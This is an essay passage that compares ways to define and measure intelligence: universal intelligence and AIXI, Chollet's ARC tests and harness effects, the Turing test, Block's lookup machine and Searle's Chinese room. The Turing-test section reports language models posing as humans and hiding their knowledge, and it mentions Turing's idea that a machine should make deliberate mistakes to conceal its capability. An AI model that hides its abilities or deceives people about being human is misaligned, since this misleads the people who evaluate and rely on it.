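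These results also undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) equates having the maximum score with being Bayes-optimal, which means acting perfectly on a given set of prior probabilities. The most intelligent agent on this measure is therefore one that starts from the examiner's assumptions and acts on them without error. Another claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the weights, but Leike and Hutter show that every agent has it, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes all other behavior.

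One remaining standard is neither trivial nor dependent on the machine. It requires an agent's average shortfall from the best achievable result to shrink towards zero in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't meet this standard, but an agent that explores more can. However, the best achievable result depends on the agent's current situation, so an agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter. Meeting the standard also requires an agent to try things it knows are likely to be disastrous, which few people would consider the highest form of intelligence.

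A defender can reasonably reply that the rigged machines are contrived, since the theorems show that some machines ruin the ranking, not that all sensible ones disagree. But this reply needs an account of which machines are sensible. Markus Müller tried to provide one by ranking each machine according to how short a program the others need to imitate it, and found that the procedure has no stable result. Requiring a short interpreter on some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone must then choose the standard machine.

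The weights also matter for another objection, based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show roughly that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that problems don't count equally in their measure. That is correct, but it means that any ranking depends on the weights as much as on the agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify these weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) questions an earlier step, pointing out that any weighted sum requires success in one environment to be comparable with success in another. Someone who thinks a crow and a chatbot can't be ranked against each other will reject the sum whatever its weights are.

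### Computability, reward and the agent's place in the world

No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues object that the measure isn't feasible. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. No finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random, but if we defined "random" as passing a particular set of checks, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed. They argue that it's better to define the concept cleanly and then look for good tests. This is a good answer for a theorist, but it doesn't help someone who has to compare two real systems.

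The use of reward is harder to defend, because the formula measures how well an agent pursues goals that others set. A cat that understands exactly how to earn a treat, but would rather sit in the sun, gets the same score as a cat that hasn't understood. Legg and Hutter note that reward seems to be internal in people, like the pain of touching something hot. But if an agent had complete control of its own reward, the perfect agent would just give itself the maximum, as a person might by taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but for simplicity they include it in the environment. That prevents the agent from cheating by definition, but the formula still gives both cats the same score.

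The formula also places the agent outside its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who looks at the screen and presses buttons but knows that nothing in the game can alter their brain. Real machines run on hardware that can overheat or lose power, and someone can rewrite their programs. The problem also has a mathematical version. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the environments AIXI considers cannot include one that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is more powerful than any of them. Ordinary computable agents can in principle avoid this version of the problem, since a computable world can contain them.

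The obvious repair is to have the agent explain its own actions by the same laws as the rest of its world. Wyeth and Hutter tried this in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward copies the agent's last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions chosen to defeat it, the agent never reliably learns the pattern, though a person would spot it at once. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They prefer a repair that gives agents and environments access to the same idealised "reflective oracle", so that neither is beyond the other's computational reach, but this still assumes unlimited computation. The most radical proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, treats the agent as merely a collection of bits inside the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

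### Tests that people can run

Practical versions replace Kolmogorov complexity (K) with something easier to handle. The C-test of 1998 consists of letter series such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. It grades them by Kt, a computable relative of K due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for about a thousand steps (roughly 2¹⁰) scores about 30 bits, and a systematic search would find it within about 2³⁰ steps. The test admits only series with one clear answer. Hernández-Orallo (2026), one of its designers, explains in *Artificiality's First Exam* that it rejects "a, b, b, c, c" because two rules of about equal length fit the series. "The nth letter n times" continues with c, and "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d.

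This requirement makes the C-test less sensitive to the reference machine. Legg and Hutter mainly object that the person taking the test only watches. A series of letters never requires anyone to explore, or to give up a reward now for a larger one later.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested agents by having them interact with environments, which were randomly generated programs in a language with eight basic commands. Short programs are generated more often, so simpler environments automatically count for more. They also ran each program with its rewards reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random a score of zero. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent at the bottom to a computable approximation of AIXI at the top. In shorter trials, that approximation learned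 too slowly to rank first. Small changes to the language made little difference to the results, which is encouraging, but they tried only variants of one language, and agreement with their own expectations only modestly supports the measure.

Legg and Veness also report a related experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm that keeps a table of what each action is worth in each situation. The environments were tiny and had random patterns, which they suspect suit algorithms better than people, so the experiment wasn't a fair trial of the universal measure. It still suggests that a test free of human bias could measure something far from what anyone means by intelligence. As a remedy, they mention using a more complex reference machine with, for example, three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Its scores would mean more to us but would favour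 agents suited to a world like ours.

Hernández-Orallo's new test, published in October 2026, goes further in that direction and uses a language model as the reference machine. It measures the length of a description by how improbable its words are under the model. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is therefore a short description, although a minimal computer would need the whole list spelled out. Twelve language models did worse on items that were harder by this measure (a correlation of −0.79). Because the examiner generates each series from its rule, the test can also grade problems that no current system can solve.

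That is an advance for testing, since most benchmarks become useless once systems can solve everything on them. It also makes the choice of machine deliberate rather than arbitrary. But the test is no longer universal, because an intelligent alien who had never heard of Italy would fail the series about countries. The examining model was also trained on text similar to that used to train the models it tests, so part of the correlation may reflect what is easy for language models in general.

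### New definitions, old choices

Chen judged six existing definitions by Carnap's tests and found prediction the most promising, but thought it failed to explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefit. His own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Someone who correctly forecasts rain every morning but goes out without an umbrella has only the first ability. His definition is closer to ordinary usage than prediction alone, and it doesn't require a stream of rewards. But the physicist predicts eclipses and the crow predicts where food will be, and to say which is more intelligent we still have to decide which predictions and benefits count for more.

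*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) raises a different problem, that image generators often have no clear environment to act in. It proposes measuring intelligence by indistinguishability, which is roughly whether a system's output passes for a genuine example of a concept. This covers image generators more naturally than Legg and Hutter's formula does, but the result depends on who judges the output, as theirs depends on the choice of reference machine.

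Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds the dependence into the definition. On his account, a claim that a system is generally intelligent is undefined until it specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. He proves that a tiny shift in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as general. Its score may barely change, since moving 1% of the weight to other tasks changes an average between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01, but that can be enough to push it below a pass mark. He also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. This rules out a test that is right about every system, but a particular machine can still be tested.

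Legg and Hutter's formula specifies three of the things Majumdar leaves open. It includes all computable environments, uses a chosen machine to determine their weights, and measures performance by total reward. They deliberately leave out the agent's resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

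## Is intelligence what a system can do, or how well it learns?

In Legg and Hutter's formula, slow learning lowers an agent's score only through the rewards it misses while it learns. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gives learning a much larger role in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that we can infer little about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task, however great, until we know how much knowledge its makers built in and how much practice it needed.

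### How to buy skill

Chollet's main example is chess. In the 1970s many people thought that playing chess well required the whole range of rational thought. For humans that is roughly right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also work for many other things. Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through possible moves, without any such abilities. Chollet says its builders learned little, if anything, about human thought from its success. Their methods were useful only for similar board games.

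According to Chollet, engineers can give a program skill without intelligence in two ways. One is to build in the solution. If an engineer solves an IQ-test problem and writes a program that prints the answer, the intelligence is the engineer's, and the program has no more of it than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. The other is to supply large amounts of data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. It could master any game from which enough situations can be collected, but it would still be useless at a game it had no data on.

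OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, shows how brittle skill can be when it comes from extensive training. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 of more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

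Skill that comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data can still be useful. Chollet agrees that someone who only wants a chess machine should measure how well it plays chess, but he objects to treating that measurement as evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

### The formula in words

Chollet defines intelligence, in his own plain-English version, as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided the tasks are valuable and require adaptation. Priors are whatever the system brings to a task before it starts practising. For a single task, the formula is roughly:

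value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages the result over the different ways practice might go, counting as zero any in which the learner falls short of a set level of skill. He then averages over all the tasks in a chosen scope. To measure the last three quantities, he takes the shortest program that performs the task well enough and uses Kolmogorov complexity to work out where its contents could come from.

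- Priors are the fraction of that program already contained in the system at the start.
- Experience is the relevant information that practice offers and the system hasn't yet absorbed, added up attempt by attempt.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction that is still missing if one combines the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that handles every practice example perfectly. The learner has to supply this part itself, because the test includes situations unlike those it practised on.

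Two systems might each start with 20% of the solution to a task whose generalisation difficulty is 30%. Each attempt offers a system, on average, information worth 5% of the solution that it hasn't yet absorbed. The first system absorbs all of it and reaches the required skill after 10 attempts, while the second retains almost nothing from each attempt and needs 10,000. Their experience is therefore 0.5 and 500. If the value and the skill are both set at 1, the first system scores 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and the second scores 0.3 / 500.2, or about 0.0006. The first is about 700 times as intelligent on this task, even though both reach the same skill.

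The number of attempts matters only because of the information in them. If the quick learner went through the other 9,990 attempts, its score wouldn't change, since it would have nothing left to learn from them. A system that needed no practice because its makers had built in the whole solution would score zero, since its priors would be 1 and its generalisation difficulty zero. A mind with every answer built in would also score zero, which will be hard to accept for anyone who pictures the final form of intelligence as an all-knowing mind.

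The formula also needs a fixed level of skill. Suppose the quick learner stops improving after its tenth attempt while the slow one goes on to become world-class. The quick learner wins easily if we set the required level low, but gets nothing if we set a level it never reaches. Chollet accepts this and recommends comparing systems only at a level they can all reach, which excludes cases where people might reasonably prefer the slow learner. He also says that the value of each task is subjective, and he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. Because the formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, nobody can calculate a real system's score.

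### Adaptation without Chollet's efficiency ratio

Wang also puts learning at the centre. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, but does not score it. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, his online book, explains that including insufficient knowledge and resources keeps the definition realistic, because every actual system has finite hardware, which limits how much data it can hold and how fast it can process it. An intelligent system must work within these limits, handle problems as they arrive, and remain open to ones its designers never foresaw. Wang calls a system whose responses are fixed from the start "instinctive". By Wang's definition, Deep Blue was not intelligent, however well it played, and AIXI is not intelligent because it has unlimited computation.

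Both learners in the example would count as intelligent under Wang's definition, since both improve with what they have. A system that kept adapting but never became good at anything would also count. This supports the suggestion in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that task success should play a slightly larger role.

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, proposed dropping the term AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

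They then require a definition to pass three tests. It must be feasible, meaning that a system could satisfy it, at least in theory. It must be consistent, so that what it calls "general" intelligence really is general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as not feasible, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in all computable environments. The definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet fail on consistency, because they take humans as the standard of generality, and Goldfeder and colleagues think humans are specialists. OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", fails on assessability, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

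Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view, but unlike him, they won't call it general and don't want to use human performance as the standard.

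Goldfeder and colleagues' objection to Chollet is mostly about the word "general". Chollet himself says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and his formula works the same way without the word. SAI also has trouble with the third test, because "utility" is left undefined and someone still has to choose the tasks on which to measure learning speed. The list of skills a system might learn is as endless as the list of jobs it might do. A good sample of tasks would solve this problem, but it would do the same for OpenAI's definition. Measuring speed alone also brings back Chollet's original problem, since a system with most of the solution built in will seem to learn very fast.

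### The ARC tests

Because his formula can't be calculated, Chollet published a test along with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task has an average of three pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a "before" and an "after". In one task, the "before" grids contain the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and the "after" grids show the line continuing until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker isn't told the rule, but must use the pairs to draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every square correct, within three tries.

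Chollet chose these features to make it hard for a system to score well through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data alone. The tasks assume only knowledge that humans plausibly have from birth or soon after: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of small numbers and simple geometry. They contain no words or arrows, because people have to learn what those mean. People made the tasks by hand, so an engineer can't find a single program that generated them, and Chollet kept 200 of them private. At least one of three high-IQ volunteers solved each task. As far as he knew in 2019, no existing machine-learning method could make progress on them.

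By July 2026 the best models were scoring about 98%. ARC-AGI-2, the harder set on which GPT-5 did badly, kept the same format. Even when the test tasks are private, a company can produce any number of practice puzzles in the same style, so a high score may partly reflect practice. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but it is hard to keep a test that way once it becomes famous.

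ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, describes the first two versions in its *Leaderboard* as measures of "passive" fluid intelligence. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. In one game, described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one control rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the player must reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth, but it never put the two together, and it scored zero.

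The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles, because each action gives the player some experience. Under this scoring, an ordinary person would get less than 100%, and OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would get 48%.

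On games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, the scores rose as follows, with the harness (the software around the model) given for each.

| Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the March 2026 release | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
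| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider's | 99.9% |

The early failures give some support to Chollet's distinction between skill and learning. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the actual rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept to its mistaken theory and never recovered. Someone who had seen only the first level would have thought it understood the game.

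### Where is the intelligence, in the model or the harness?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same model on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard harness as a minimal one that is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

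OpenAI had found a similar effect about five weeks earlier with a weaker model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible and fits ARC Prize's later results with Astra.

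Neither setting gives the model any information about a game, so the extra 37 points seem to reflect an ability that the model has but the standard harness hides. Most of us would also do badly at these games if our train of thought were wiped after each move, leaving only our notes, and we wouldn't take that as evidence that we couldn't learn games.

Astra's results across reasoning settings support the same conclusion. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% on the "low" setting to 62.7% on the maximum, but in the provider's harness it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% on every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the provider's harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard one at full effort. Perhaps much of the effort in the standard harness went into recovering what the model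 had already worked out.

On the other hand, keeping what one has learned is a large part of learning. Someone could fairly say that a system lacks something if it needs outside software to remember its own thoughts, and that the standard harness reveals this. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to keep, which Astra could not do reliably.

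Chollet's formula partly helps here. It applies to a whole system, including its memory and how it updates that memory, so Astra counts as a different system with each harness, and the second system learns better. The formula also distinguishes a harness that only preserves the model's own conclusions, which adds nothing to its priors about the game, from one containing a maze-solver written by engineers, which would add a lot. In a third setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze-solver, then programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize warns that this result should be credited to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

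Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness and 30.16% without it. This deserves less weight than ARC Prize's tests because the company is reporting on its own product. If the result holds up, a harness can also have a large effect on models other than OpenAI's.

### What ARC Prize concludes

In the provider's harness, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it says that this did not happen. Once a frontier model has understood a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. In a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

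ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which are rare in the real world. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result impressive but says the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

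"As efficiently as a human can" also depends on which resource one counts. Astra is more efficient than people in actions but not in money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or at least $139 a game, since ARC-AGI-3 has only 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent. In 2019 Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that a definition might include, but he left them out of his formula. If energy were included, Astra would rank far below the people it beat.

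### Does it matter if learning took ten years?

Not everyone accepts that intelligence is efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, allows that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but one of its speakers doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. A sharper objection is that slow learning doesn't lessen the ability learned. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues illustrated this in *Nature* in February 2026 with a chess master who needed ten years to learn.

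Chollet can agree with that. His two learners end up equally skilled, and he denies only that their skill is their intelligence. To find out whether the disagreement is about more than the word "intelligence", we need a case where how long the learning took affects what happens next.

Suppose two chess masters are equally good, but one took ten years to reach that level and the other took two. Both then try a version of chess with new rules for the bishops. If they adapt equally fast, the first player's ten years probably reflected a bad teacher or a lack of opponents, and it would be silly to count them against the player now. But if the first player needs years again while the second plays well within days, most people would say the second has something the first lacks, even though they are still equals at ordinary chess. Having learned slowly doesn't reduce a present ability, as the objection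 says, but it can be evidence that someone will learn slowly again, which matters whenever the task is going to change.

Language models are a harder case because they learn at two speeds. Training takes more text than anyone could read, which is very slow learning by human standards. Yet Astra, once trained, worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical player. If training gave it knowledge about games like these, then some of that efficiency came from the knowledge, which Chollet's formula would count among its priors. If training gave it a general ability to discover rules, then the training is more like the master's ten years, and its length doesn't count against the ability. Chollet concedes that the line between knowledge and ability is subjective, because knowledge itself makes learning easier.

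The earlier models brought prior knowledge of games. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking the ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Astra's notes, by contrast, record objects, positions and planned moves in a compact algebra that it devised for each game. That suggests a general ability, but the games are small, turn-based puzzles on a grid, and a model's training data may include thousands of those. A better test would measure whether the number of actions stays low as the tasks become less like anything in the training data. Outsiders can't run that test properly while companies keep their training data secret.

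## Does intelligent behaviour prove intelligence?

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on a player's moves, and Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's rewards. Neither measures what happens inside the system. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the mathematician Alan Turing defended judging machines by their behaviour. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, because answering it seemed to require surveying how people use the words "machine" and "think". He proposed replacing it with a question that an experiment could settle.

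Turing described a party game in which a man and a woman, out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions in writing, and the man tries to pass as the woman. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to say which is which. Writing hides the machine's looks and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing granted that a machine might think in its own way and still fail, so he offered the game as a sufficient test of thinking, not a necessary one. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

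### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes an experiment that used the standard version of the test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was the human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the AI half the time.

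Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, played some games with little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In other games they also had a persona prompt, which told them to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that picks out keywords and turns the user's own statements into questions. Over 1,023 games, the results were:

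| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the actual humans. Even without the persona, it met Turing's 70% standard, since interrogators identified the real person in only 64% of games. But ELIZA, a keyword program, almost met that standard too. Online workers identified the real person in only 73% of games against it, so the standard can't be a good test of thinking.

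The same model, GPT-4.5, succeeded twice as often when it had instructions to say little and hide what it knew. Jones and Bergen reply that adapting so easily to a prompt is part of what makes these models capable. That's fair, but the ability here is mostly acting. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, and some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. Longer games with expert interrogators would be harder to win, but a brilliant machine would still have to hide how capable it was. Turing expected this, and suggested that the machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

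### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that conversational intelligence can't be defined as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, even though this definition doesn't depend on a gullible judge or require a machine to seem human. He imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Its replies are always sensible because a person thought of each one in advance. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to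 the programmers.

Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop calling the man a genius as soon as we learned his method, even though his moves would be just as good. Block claims only that some processes disqualify a system from being intelligent, however well it behaves. He doesn't conclude that an intelligent being must work the way we do, and he would accept Martians with quite different mental processes as intelligent.

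Nobody could build the machine. With an alphabet of 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible texts of 1,000 characters, which is roughly 200 words. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the texts are gibberish and wouldn't need storing, but Block's rough estimate for an hour of sensible talk is even higher, at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, but if the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, the machine would still need replies to 30⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷³⁹, different inputs.

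Block thinks it doesn't matter that his machine is physically impossible, because a definition of intelligence has to be right in every conceivable case, including cases that physics forbids. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we would reject it without waiting for a better one. He also points out that the physical laws that rule out his machine are about how much information fits into a space, while a theory of intelligence is supposed to be about minds.

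The obvious fix is to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without using resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation excludes Block's machine more directly, because a finished lookup table never adapts. Block answers that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded his point, because the condition concerns how the system produces its behaviour. He also argues that if the system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, a cleverly compressed version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, because nobody knows whether our brains avoid it.

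Finally, Block describes a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the motion of every particle in your body. The computation it needs doesn't grow exponentially, because it solves the same equations over and over. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, since it is calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy. That seems much less obvious than his comparison of the table to a toaster. The simulation can answer a question nobody foresaw, and it does so through steps that correspond to the steps in your brain. Many people who deny that the table is intelligent would call the simulation intelligent.

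Block's argument refutes the definition, but it does much less to undermine behaviour as evidence of intelligence. If a system of limited size gives sensible answers to an enormous range of new questions, it must be doing something other than retrieving them all from storage. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, replies that the argument never depended on size, and that large language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers while being far smaller than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

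### Symbols and what they mean

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that running a program, however sophisticated, isn't enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the shapes against the rules and passes back other shapes. To the people outside, the replies read like those of a native speaker. Searle is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

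The best-known answer is the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one part of the room and that understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, just as no single neuron understands English. Searle responds that he could memorise the rulebook, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

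A defender of the systems reply can say that the man would have two systems in one head, and that asking the English speaker what he understands tells us nothing about the other. Once we add numbers, Searle's man with a rulebook sounds as much like a trick as this reply does. A network with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, without breaks, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce just one. Our intuitions about what such a process could understand probably aren't very reliable. But the systems reply only shows that Searle's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands anything. It gives no positive reason to think it does.

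The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on form has nothing from which to learn meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the link between those forms and something outside language that a speaker wants to convey. In their example, two people stranded on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to say.

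Today's chatbots would give sensible advice about the bear. That counts against the prediction if we apply it to them, although their training text, unlike the octopus's, is full of bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could still say that good advice is just more form, but then their claim no longer predicts any failure and becomes much more like Searle's. Their claim also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that connects words to other things, and many current models learn from pictures as well as text.

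### A body or a point of view

Searle thought that putting his program in a robot with cameras and motors would make no difference, because the man in the room would just receive more symbols. Others think a body matters a great deal. In City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* (2026), the philosopher Sebastian Sunday Grève proposes extending Turing's test with ideas from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti. The extended test would give more weight to how an agent perceives, acts and learns in its surroundings, but it would still leave open whether passing is enough. In the same article, Bai Tongdong suggests a "Mencian test" of compassion, named after the Confucian philosopher Mencius, and asks whether an AI that responded perfectly to suffering would have moral intelligence or only imitate it convincingly.

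Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, whose *Nature* comment infers general intelligence from behaviour, deny that intelligence needs a body. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious reason for requiring one is that intelligence depends on adapting to feedback from an environment. That is a better argument for embodiment, but it requires a body only as a means of getting feedback, and a program can get feedback without one, as GPT-6 Astra did from the ARC-AGI-3 games.

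The philosopher Tim Crane's condition is harder for a program to meet. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he agreed with a summary of his view according to which having a mind requires being an organism with a single point of view. A chatbot's underlying model answers hundreds of thousands of people at once, in as many different voices, and if one person produced all that text we would suspect a mental breakdown.

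The number of users seems to be the weaker half of this argument, since someone can download a small model and run a single conversation on a laptop. Crane could reply that a laptop still isn't an organism, but then his argument would rest entirely on the requirement of an organism, which needs its own defence. His condition also concerns minds rather than intelligence. Intelligence, he told Arnold, is an evaluative concept with no hidden nature to discover, and to call an action or a thought intelligent is to judge how well someone did it. People who think unintelligently are still thinking. On this view, a machine without a mind doesn't think at all, however good its answers are.

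### Prediction in bacteria and chatbots

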